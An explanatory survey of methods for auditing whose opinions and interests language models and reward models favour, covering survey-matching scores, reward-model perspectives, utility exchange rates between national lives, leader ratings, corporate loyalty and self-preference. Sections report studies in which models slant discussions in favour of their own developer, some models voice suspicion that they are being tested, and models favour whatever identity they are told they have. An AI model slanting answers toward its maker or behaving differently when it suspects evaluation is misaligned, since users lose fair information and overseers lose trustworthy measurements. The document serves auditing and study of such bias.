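An assistant favors the user too much if it tells each party to the same dispute that they did nothing wrong, if a user's stored notes change its account of the facts or of who did wrong, or if it leaves out a serious harm to someone absent. In less obvious cases, an auditor can estimate how much extra weight it gives the user's interests. She presents actions that benefit the user by 1 unit and harm another person by increasing amounts, based on a survey of people in both positions. If the assistant keeps recommending the action until the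 harm passes 4 units, it is weighing the user's interests about four times as heavily as the other person's.

She can compare that figure with the allowance she wrote down before measuring. She should then repeat the test with users from A and B. If the assistant stops at 4 for A's users but at 2 for B's, it gives A's users twice the allowance, even if both figures are below her limit.

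## Measuring whose opinions a model reflects

Outsiders who can't see a model's training text or identify its raters can still give it a survey that thousands of people have already answered. They can then measure the opinion match, which is how close the model's distribution of answers is to a group's. Opinion match differs from familiarity with a group, because a model may predict one group's answers accurately when a prompt asks for them but give another group's answers when the prompt mentions no group. A close match also doesn't prove that the group influenced the model, because a group that supplied no data may share the opinions of one that did.

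### From survey answers to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, worked out a procedure that later studies adapted.

1. Choose questions from a survey that used a representative sample and reports answers by group. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and compared models with 60 American groups. They called the collection OpinionQA.
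2. Give the model each question with lettered options, and record the probability that it continues with each letter. Leave out any option to refuse, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. If the developer doesn't reveal these probabilities, ask the question many times and count the answers.
3. Measure the distance between the model's distribution and each group's.
4. Divide each distance by the largest possible one, subtract the result from 1, and average over all the questions. The resulting match runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the distributions are identical.
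5. Rank the groups by their match.

Suppose a survey asks whether grown children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Agree | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| Disagree | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| Strongly disagree | 25% | 10% | 20% |

These answers have an order, so "agree" should count as closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" does. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For ordered answers, this equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The model's running totals are 5%, 20% and 80%, A's are 10%, 35% and 75%, and B's are 35%, 75% and 90%, so

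distance to A = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25

distance to B = 0.30 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.95.

The largest possible distance is 3, when everyone in one group strongly agrees and everyone in the other strongly disagrees. The match is therefore 1 − 0.25/3 = 0.92 for A and 1 − 0.95/3 = 0.68 for B.

Those numbers mean little without a comparison. A and B match each other at 0.73, so the model is further from B than A is. A model with no view, which gave each answer a probability of 25%, would match A at 0.90 and B at 0.83. A model that always gave A's most popular answer, "disagree", would match A at only 0.77. The measure favours models that spread their answers out, so an auditor should report the no-view model's match with every group alongside the real model's.

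Some questions have answers with no order. For these, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

distance = √[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)], where KL(P, M) = Σ p × log₂(p/m).

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and the sum runs over the answers. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

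Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose that answer. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity score is 0.55 with Americans, 0.49 with Turks and 0.22 with Russians, where 1 means identical answers. Americans are the closest of the three to the model, but on this question they are closer to Russians (0.63) than to the model, so a ranking can show which group is closest without showing whether the model represents that group well.

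### Whose opinions seven reward models scored highly

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) applied the procedure to seven open reward models. Reward models don't choose among lettered options, so Yang had each model score every possible answer to a question and then converted the scores into shares.

One set of questions came from PRISM, the international collection of ratings described earlier. The reward models' match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. The match depended much more on the reward model than on the group.

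The other set was 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered answers. The 60 American groups ranked in a similar order by how closely each of the seven models matched them, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The models best matched Southerners and people with less schooling. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with strong political views ranked low.

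The models' rankings matched much more closely for some traits than others. Their rank correlation was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.45 for regions and 0.42 for levels of education. The finding about Southerners and people with less schooling therefore averages over models whose rankings matched only moderately on those traits. On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits were mostly lower, between 0.08 and 0.66. Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the seven results are not independent.

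Yang then tried to correct the ranking with prompts that described a person from the target group, told the model to answer as a member of that group, or included a survey question that revealed the person's group. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small), and reward models usually matched a group better without the prompt. This isn't very surprising, since developers train reward models to score answers, not to play roles. The result leaves open whether training on more comparisons from a badly matched group would help.

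### Turning scores into shares

Yang's conversion gives each answer the share

e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers.

This formula extends the Bradley-Terry model from two answers to several, so for a well-fitted reward model it predicts how many raters would pick each answer. But the prediction holds only if the scores are on the scale that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and not all developers of reward models use that scale.

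Suppose a reward model scores the four answers about ageing parents, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", as 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows what happens when we multiply all the scores by the same number. In the third group, 25% of people choose each answer.

| Scores multiplied by | Share for "disagree" | Match with A | Match with B | Match with the divided group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
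| 0.25 | 27% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The reward model ranks the answers the same way in every row, and a developer could cancel the multiplication by changing the penalty in tuning. Yet the match with A varies almost as much as Yang's seven models did on PRISM, and the best-matched group changes too. When the scores are close together, the evenly divided group is the best match, whatever the model has learned.

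Real reward models differ far more than the rows of this table. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores for sentences that differed only in whether a person was "he" or "she". The average gap for an occupation was about 27 points in one reward model and 0.002 in another. Yang's formula would turn the first gap into a near-certain preference for one pronoun and the second into an even split. Neither model was among Yang's seven, but the result shows why we can't safely apply the same formula to every reward model.

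Yang's range from 0.732 to 0.930 may therefore reflect the spacing of the scores more than the opinions behind them. Spacing has less effect on the ranking of groups, but it can still affect it. If Southerners and people with less schooling divide more evenly over the answers, reward models with closely spaced scores would match them best by default. An auditor can test for this by comparing the ranking with the one the no-view model produces, and by repeating the analysis with the scores multiplied by several numbers. A better solution is to choose the multiplier that best predicts how real raters split on pairs the reward model has not seen.

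The seven models are also old. Yang tested them between March and November 2024, and all came from projects published in 2023. Their ranking of American groups may not hold for the reward models developers use now.

### A newer test of what reward models prefer

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models in 2026. Sixteen were dedicated reward models. The other 11 were language models tuned directly on comparisons, and they can also be used to score answers. The researchers checked how the models scored statements about groups, rather than comparing the models with groups of people.

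One test paired a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. The table shows how often Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, scored the contradicting sentence higher.

| Subject of the stereotype | Contradicting sentence scored higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 36% |
| Profession | 42% |
| Race | 57% |
| Religion | 60% |
| All pairs | 49% |

The total looks neutral only because opposite leanings cancel out. On gender, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models clearly preferred stereotypes, and none clearly preferred the reverse. On race, seven leaned toward stereotypes and seven leaned against them. Yang had also tested the seven older models for stereotypes and found that they leaned in different directions.

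A single test can mislead in other ways. Another reward model, ArmoRM-8B, was almost perfectly neutral between "he" and "she", but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models the researchers studied closely. Reward models that placed high on RewardBench, a standard ranking, tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes but not gender ones.

None of this shows whose opinions the reward models share, because members of a group may reject a stereotype about themselves, accept it or disagree with each other about it. But scores can cancel out in the same way when we measure how well a model's opinions match a group's. A model that matches B well on trade and badly on family duty may look average overall, so an auditor interested in opinions about ageing parents should report the match for family questions separately.

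### What the early studies found in finished models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Models that had only been pretrained best matched people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models moved towards liberal, educated and wealthier people. The table shows two of the OpenAI models.

| Group | davinci, pretraining only | text-davinci-003, tuned on feedback |
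|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model matched each of these groups less well. It usually gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, while real groups are divided. For example, it gave President Biden a 99% approval rating, higher than real Democrats did. It often expressed the typical liberal's opinion as if every liberal held it.

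The groups the model matched best resembled the young, well-educated InstructGPT contractors, though OpenAI may have used other raters for its commercial models. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

All 60 groups were also closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

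Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers were still not closest to those of people who mainly speak those languages. When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model did give answers closest to those of Russians, but it sometimes produced a caricature. For example, it gave a 74% probability that a Russian would call sex between unmarried adults immoral, when about 31% of Russians did.

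Neither study isolates the effect of tuning. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) came closer in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* by testing the same models at successive stages of training. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven chosen countries had answered. The next table shows how much better two versions of Meta's Llama 2 matched Americans than people elsewhere. A negative number means the model matched Americans less well.

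| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The gap between the United States and Western countries such as Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other models showed similar trends, and all of them went from matching Nigerians better than Americans to matching Americans better.

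This is the best evidence here that tuning can move a model towards American opinion. However, Ryan and colleagues did not do the tuning themselves, so they couldn't tell whether the example answers, the comparisons or the choice of prompts caused the shift. Some of the shift may also reflect confidence more than opinion, because tuned models tend to concentrate their answers on fewer options, which by itself changes which countries they match best. Durmus and colleagues also found that changing the amount of feedback training for Anthropic's model made little difference to whose opinions it matched.

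Tuning can make a model more useful to everyone and still widen the gap between groups. Ryan and colleagues also had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. Before tuning, accuracy differed by no more than about one percentage point across the three groups. Tuning raised accuracy for all three, but most for the Americans, and the gap grew to as much as 17 points.

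### Results for newer models

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 21 finished language models with 15,000 people is more recent than any of these surveys. It found that the models lean towards secular and self-expression values, which agrees in direction with the earlier studies, but it doesn't rank social groups.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small Llama and Qwen models with people who had judged how harmful online messages were. The researchers built a profile of each model from the cases in which its label differed from every person's label, then found the quarter of people whose own profiles were most similar. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall in that quarter. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other collections of messages, about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa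 and 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania did.

The researchers suggest that the models learned this leaning in pretraining. They add that a shortage of African raters can't explain it, because young African men were the largest group in the collection, with 169 people. That argument holds only if the models were trained on those people's labels, which the study doesn't show. The difference is also small, since a share of 22% among 169 people is only about one standard error below 25%. When the profile came from the same collection as the raters, one Llama model was closer than average to the young African men. The study is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence of a pattern.

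### Why a reward model and a finished model can disagree

Yang's reward models best matched the opinions of people with less schooling, while OpenAI's tuned models best matched those of educated people. These are different models from different developers, so the contrast doesn't show that tuning reversed the pattern. Even a reward model and the language model trained on its scores can match different groups.

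Ryan and colleagues used Starling, a reward model that Yang also tested, to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. The language model trained on Starling's scores kept roughly the ranking of its base model instead of adopting Starling's. The researchers explain that few questions of this kind came up in tuning, so the reward model's preferences about countries had no chance to influence the language model.

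The starting point matters even on questions that do come up. In the earlier example of tuning with a strong penalty, most raters preferred the duty answer, but the finished model gave it only 27% of the time. On a survey test, that reward model would score closer to B and the finished model closer to A.

Example answers can add to the difference, because they train the language model without passing through the reward model. An auditor should test both the reward model and the finished model. If only the reward model matches B, collecting more comparisons from B may change little until the developer also changes the prompts, the example answers or the penalty.

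### Whether a survey test measures a stable opinion

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned three assumptions behind these tests: that a match is a property of the model rather than of how researchers ask, that agreeing with a culture on a few issues predicts agreeing with it on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found significant limitations and called for routine robustness checks.

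*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the use of a popular political questionnaire to test models. Most earlier researchers had forced models to pick one of its options. When models could reply freely, they gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed with the wording of the question and how the researchers forced a choice. The researchers also point out that real users rarely ask a chatbot survey questions.

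*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the same questionnaire by citing a 2024 study by David Rozado, which found that models leaned the same way politically across many different tests. Both findings can be true, because a model may lean left on every test while its exact answers vary a good deal. That would support a broad claim about the direction of a model's lean, but not a ranking of 60 groups whose match scores differ by 0.02.

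Reward models are also sensitive to wording. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests of everyday moral judgment, a leading reward model ranked the acceptable action first in 39% of pairs. With clearer instructions in the prompt, it did so in more than 99%, so a survey that used only the first prompt would have badly misjudged the model.

Each of these problems calls for a different check.

| Problem | Check |
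|---|---|
| The model favours whichever option comes first | Ask with the options in several orders and average the results |
| The answer depends on the wording | Use several versions, including one that reverses the statement |
| The model has to pick an option | Ask the question as a user would, and have people judge which way the answer leans |
| The model often refuses | Report how often it refuses, alongside the match |
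| The result depends on which questions are included | Rank the groups again on random selections of questions |
| A match on one topic may not extend to others | Rank the groups separately for each topic |

Suppose a model chooses duty over choice 60% of the time when duty is listed first and 30% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 45%, but the order alone moves the result by 30 percentage points. Averaging removes the effect of position but doesn't show that the model has a settled opinion, so the auditor should also report the 30-point difference.

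Refusals need similar care. If a model declines to answer 90 times in 100 and says "disagree" the other ten times, leaving out the refusals makes it look certain. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested refused only 1 or 2% of the time in the multiple-choice format, so leaving out refusals would have changed the results little. The effect could be much larger for a model trained to avoid controversy.

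Some of the studies ran some of these checks. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and other orders of the options, and their main results held. Yang tried many prompt formats and found no significant change in how reward models ranked the answers, but tested only one question. The evidence supports the critics' point about topics. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, the group that a model matched best overall was also its best match on 39% to 62% of individual topics, depending on the model. Even generally liberal models matched conservatives on religion. A model's overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to its opinions on a single topic, such as caring for parents.

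Asking the model questions as users would is the most valuable check, because it measures the answers people receive. For the question about the mother, an auditor could collect 200 answers to different versions of the daughter's message. Readers from both groups would mark each answer as leaning towards duty, towards choice or towards neither. If the survey puts the model close to A but its open answers lean towards duty, the open answers should count for more.

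### Testing a reward model on each group's own choices

A reward model can be tested more directly, without a survey. The auditor takes comparisons made by members of each group but not used to train the model, and counts how often the model scores the person's chosen answer higher. This measures familiarity. It avoids Yang's conversion because multiplying all the scores by 5 doesn't change which answer scores higher.

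The auditor should test the reward model on people whose comparisons were all kept out of its training data. Otherwise, the model may do well on B because it has learned the habits of the few members of B it was trained on. She should also average the results for each person before averaging over the group, so that people who made many comparisons don't count more than others. Both groups should judge the same pairs. PRISM doesn't allow this, but the shared prompts in Community Alignment do, provided the reward model's developer hasn't trained on them.

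Ouyang and colleagues' test on left-out contractors took this form, but only within one small team. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also report accuracy, but they compare reward models with one official answer per item. That comparison can't show whether the models predict some groups better than others.

Suppose a reward model predicts 72% of group A's choices and 60% of group B's. Before concluding that it fits A's preferences better, an auditor needs to know how much the members of each group agree with one another. If A's members typically split 80 to 20 on a pair of responses, even a model that always picked the majority's choice would predict only 80% of their choices. If B's members split 65 to 35, the limit is 65%. Random guessing would predict 50%, so the reward model gains 22 of the 30 possible points above chance for A and 10 of the 15 for B, or 73% and 67%. Most of the apparent gap comes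 from greater disagreement within B.

Easy pairs can hide the opposite problem. In most comparisons, one answer is clearer or more accurate, and both groups prefer it. Suppose groups A and B prefer the same answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs and opposite answers in the other 200. For simplicity, assume everyone within a group agrees.

| Pairs | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 on which the groups agree | 75% | 75% |
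| 200 on which they disagree | 75% | 25% |
| All 1,000 | 75% | 65% |

On the pairs where the two groups disagree, the reward model scores A's choice higher three times in four, although from the overall figures it appears only somewhat less accurate for B. The auditor should therefore use one set of people from each group to identify the disputed pairs in advance, and another set to measure the model's accuracy on those pairs.

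She also needs enough data. With 1,000 independent comparisons from each group, a gap of less than about four percentage points could easily be chance. With 200 disputed pairs, that threshold rises to about nine points, and it is higher if a few people made most of the choices.

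## Testing whether a model favours the people it knows best

A model can reproduce group A's opinions and predict group A's choices better than group B's, yet still weigh the two groups equally when their interests conflict. An auditor has to make the model choose between the groups, and vary what each stands to gain or lose, to find out whose welfare it puts first.

### Turning choices into rates of exchange

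In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this on a large scale. They showed models short descriptions of two states of the world and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Their main set of 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

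The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that uses the bell curve instead of the logistic function. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o's answers to this kind of question therefore form a fairly consistent ranking.

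To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people from each country were saved from terminal illness. They fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = s × ln N + c,

where N is the number of people, s is how steeply utility rises with that number, and c is the utility of saving one person. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10. If two countries have the same s, one life from the first is worth

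e^((c1 − c2) / s)

lives from the second.

Dividing by s can turn a mild preference into a large exchange rate when s is small. Suppose a model picks one Japanese patient over one American 68% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.46 if the two variances sum to 1. With s = 1, the implied exchange rate is 1.6 American lives per Japanese life. With s = 0.2, it is 10. The preference between two single patients is the same in both cases, but in the second the model responds much less to the number of people. An auditor should therefore report s alongside the rate.

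### What the method found about nationality

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The published version of their paper ranks 11 countries from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The widely repeated claim that one Nigerian life was worth roughly 20 American ones comes from the blogger Arctotherium, who interpreted their plot that way in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, which Pirate Wires republished.

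If models simply favoured the people they knew best, the result would be the reverse, with Americans near the top. Americans write much more of the web text that developers use than Nigerians do, and the models that Jian and colleagues tested predicted North Americans' survey answers especially well.

The ranking doesn't show that familiarity has no effect, because something else may have outweighed it. The 11 countries also differ in wealth, in health care and in what people write about them. Even the stakes may be unequal, since a typical Nigerian patient is younger and has more years to lose. (Japan's population is older than America's, though, so age can't explain the whole order.)

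### How much depends on the question

The original question doesn't specify what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. A model could read the two options as separate pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, without assuming that anyone dies as a result. A critic reran the experiment with the released code and then reworded each option to state who would be saved and who would die. The first three columns of figures give the value of one life relative to a Japanese life.

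| Wording | Nigeria | Japan | United States | American lives per Nigerian life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.87 | 1 | 0.16 | 11.7 |
| With deaths stated | 1.21 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

The order of the three countries stayed the same, but most of the gap disappeared. The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to compare the states of the world each piece of news implies, and that the outcomes were not supposed to exclude each other. He agreed the paper should have made this clearer. He added that the rates came much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering, and that a model has no single utility function for all contexts.

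That reply explains the drop, but it weakens the paper's claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" one country's lives for another's. A trade requires giving something up, and the original wording doesn't make clear that anyone has to. A gap of two to one would still be serious if it persisted in real decisions.

In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions among pages of software code. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. But a correlation doesn't change if every gap shrinks by the same proportion. In the critic's rerun, both gaps shrank by about 70% on a logarithmic scale, so the correlation between the two wordings would be almost perfect even though the rates are very different.

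Another worry is that models sometimes pick the first option whatever it contains. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference between the options. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and always chose the car over $1,000. Averaging the results from both orders counts the $3,000 choice as a tie, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models, which supports their interpretation.

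It is less clear whether the answers predict what a model would do. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This links the utilities to freely written answers, but a system allocating medical care would have far more information than the two sentences a model chooses between in the test.

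### Later versions of the test

Arctotherium has applied a similar method to newer models. Repeating the test can show whether a pattern extends beyond GPT-4o, but the same objection applies if the original wording is reused.

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2026) reports clear differences in which people, companies and countries are favoured by current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. To compare countries, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the dashboard, asks each model which of two it trusts more to be a force for good and whose growing influence it would welcome more. The model gives a brief reason before it chooses. A Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into scores like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of being picked.

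These questions don't measure whose welfare a model puts first. A model might distrust a government for jailing its critics and still value that country's citizens as highly as any other country's. The questions also don't include numbers of people or amounts of benefit, so nobody can use the answers to calculate an exchange rate between lives.

### Favour towards leaders and countries

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on domestic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment. They ran each model between 1,200 and 10,000 times.

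All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above the neutral score of 3. They rated Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping below it, except that DeepSeek rated Xi favourably on most topics. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, still rated Macron above Xi. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

An auditor's conclusion can depend on which comparison they use. DeepSeek doesn't rate Xi especially favourably relative to the other people it rates, but it rates him more favourably than other models do, and this difference grows when the questions are in simplified Chinese.

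Familiarity explains little of this. The training data surely contains at least as much about Trump as about Macron, but the models rate Trump lower. The tone of the text is a better explanation, especially since DeepSeek reports that 46% of the documents in its training data were in English and less than 6% in Chinese. The low score its model gives Xi on human rights fits Western coverage of him. Tone could also explain why Xi's ratings rise in Chinese, though stricter rules for Chinese answers could have the same effect.

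DeepSeek's written reasoning is some evidence of such rules. When DeepSeek rated Xi, its reasoning routinely included references to avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its answer then left them out. This suggests that the developer's restrictions contributed to the score, but doesn't show how much they raised it. As with the dashboard, a rating of a leader isn't direct evidence of how a model would treat the people he governs.

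### Favour towards the company that made the model

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, ran a better-controlled test. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them in response to 25 kinds of prompt. Other models then scored how favourable each discussion was. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before running the main test.

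Their measure accounts for the fact that some scandals may be worse than others and some models may be more favourable to every company. Suppose that, on a favourability scale from 0 to 1, xAI's models average 0.55 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on the rest, while other companies' models average 0.40 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on the rest. xAI's models are 0.05 more favourable to xAI than to others, and the other models are 0.10 less favourable to it, so the partiality of xAI's models is 0.15. The table shows the actual estimates and how many stories the researchers found about each company before selecting the most damaging ones.

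| Company | Partiality | 95% interval | Stories found |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 99 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 99 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 405 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 775 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 25 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | 419 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | 755 |

The effects for the first four companies are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. On the 1-to-5 scale the judges used to score discussions, xAI's effect is about 0.6 points and OpenAI's is about 0.14. A user would have trouble noticing either in a single conversation.

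Here too, familiarity is a poor explanation. Google had plenty of coverage, but its models showed no partiality, while models from xAI and DeepSeek, which had much less coverage, showed the largest effects. More importantly, most public text about a company is available to every developer. If that text made models favour OpenAI, it would do so for every developer's models, and comparing them would cancel out the effect.

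Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes and can't tell which is right. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have made them partial by accident, for example by training on employees' writing, which is likely to be plentiful and flattering. Or the model may have developed the aim of protecting the company by itself. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial. That could be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Two Claude models voiced suspicions that they were being tested in at least 23 answers, when a story was too recent for them to know about.

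### Telling a model that it is someone else

A model may also favour a company because it identifies with that company. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this by varying the identity they gave a model. They gave the model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. A model with no preference would still favour its own name in 50% of its answers.

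| What GPT-4o was told | Answers that favoured GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| The usual instructions on ChatGPT's website | 98% |
| Nothing, through the developers' interface | 53% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% |
| That it was Gemini | 0.2% |

GPT-4o had read the same text about both companies in every row, so familiarity can't explain why the preference appeared, vanished and reversed. The results also held when the other model was "Kingo", which the researchers had invented. Telling a model that it was not ChatGPT didn't produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name isn't enough. The reversal was incomplete for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no clear preference between itself and GPT when told that it was GPT.

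Matching words is very different from deciding who gets medical care, but Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and technology proposals. They also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash readily answered that they were Claude when given no instructions about their identity. Finke and Casper tested the same two models through a similar interface. If some of the models they tested couldn't correctly identify their developer, their study may have underestimated the loyalty of finished products, which usually can. Repeating it with models given their true identity in some runs and a false one in others would show how much of the effect depends on identification.

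### Separating the possible causes

Each explanation predicts something different, so an auditor can change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The better-known group gains, even if the text about it is neutral | Change the amount of information but keep the tone |
| Tone of the text | The group with more favourable coverage gains | Change the tone but keep the amount |
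| Safety training | Favour appears or changes during tuning | Test the model before and after tuning |
| The developer's aims | The developer, or a cause or government it protects, gains | Compare models from several developers on the same cases |
| Identification with the maker | Favour follows the identity the model is given | Tell the same model that it is a different one |

Tone and safety training are the most likely explanations for GPT-4o's ranking of countries. Training a model not to demean poorer countries might lead it to favour them rather than treat them equally. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect this is due to overlapping pretraining data. But the models had also been tuned in similar ways, so the similarity doesn't rule out safety training as a cause.

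### A test that isolates familiarity

None of these studies changed how much a model had learned about a group while keeping everything else the same. Kumar and colleagues varied the motives given for AI users in their invented articles, but not how much the model learned about those users. An experiment with invented groups could vary that amount alone.

Suppose a health service has one home-care nurse, and two villages, A and B, both need her. The villages are invented, so no model has read about them and no developer has an interest in either. The user lives in neither, so the model can't favour one village by siding with the user.

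First, the auditor gives the model 90 short statements by residents of A about their food, work and festivals, and 10 by residents of B, plus enough neutral text about B's rocks and weather to make the two villages equally prominent. The statements have the same tone, and none is relevant to how badly anyone needs a nurse. The auditor then has the model predict residents' answers to new questions. If its predictions aren't more accurate for A, the reading hasn't made A more familiar and the test can't go ahead.

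Next, the model decides where to send the nurse in several hundred cases. Each case states how many people she would keep out of hospital in each village, and the auditor varies the two numbers independently. Stating them matters because a model that has to guess B's needs might discount them for lack of evidence, as the earlier calculation showed, without favouring anyone. The auditor then fits

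log-odds of siding with A = a + bA × A's stake − bB × B's stake.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model picks A to the chance that it picks B. The coefficients bA and bB show how strongly the model responds to each additional person in A and in B, and the ratio bA/bB measures partiality. If the ratio is 2, one person in A counts as much as two in B. The constant a measures any preference for A or B that doesn't depend on the stakes.

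The stakes must vary, because these two kinds of favour can look the same when the stakes are equal. In the table, the first model has a = 0, bA = 1 and bB = 0.5. The second has a = 1 and responds equally to both villages, with bA = bB = 0.5.

| A's stake | B's stake | First model sides with A | Second model sides with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 8 | 8 | 98% | 73% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 27% |

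The first model counts each person in B at half weight, so the more people A has at stake, the more extra people B needs. The second model gives A a fixed advantage, which B can overcome by having two more people at stake. An auditor should report both a and the ratio, since either can keep B from getting the nurse.

She should also check whether the model responds to the logarithm of the stakes, as Mazeika and colleagues assume in their curves. If it does, and bA and bB both equal b, the ratio is 1. But the model is still indifferent only when B's stake is e^(a/b) times A's, so the ratio misses the favour, which is in the constant a. Plotting the stakes at which the model switches sides would show the favour under either formula.

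A ratio of 2 could still come from something about A's name or the way its residents write. To rule this out, the auditor repeats the experiment with a fresh copy of the model that reads 90 statements from B and 10 from A. Suppose bA/bB is 2.4 when the model knows A better and 0.6 when it knows B better. Then

effect of familiarity = √(2.4 / 0.6) = 2

everything else that favours A = √(2.4 × 0.6) = 1.2.

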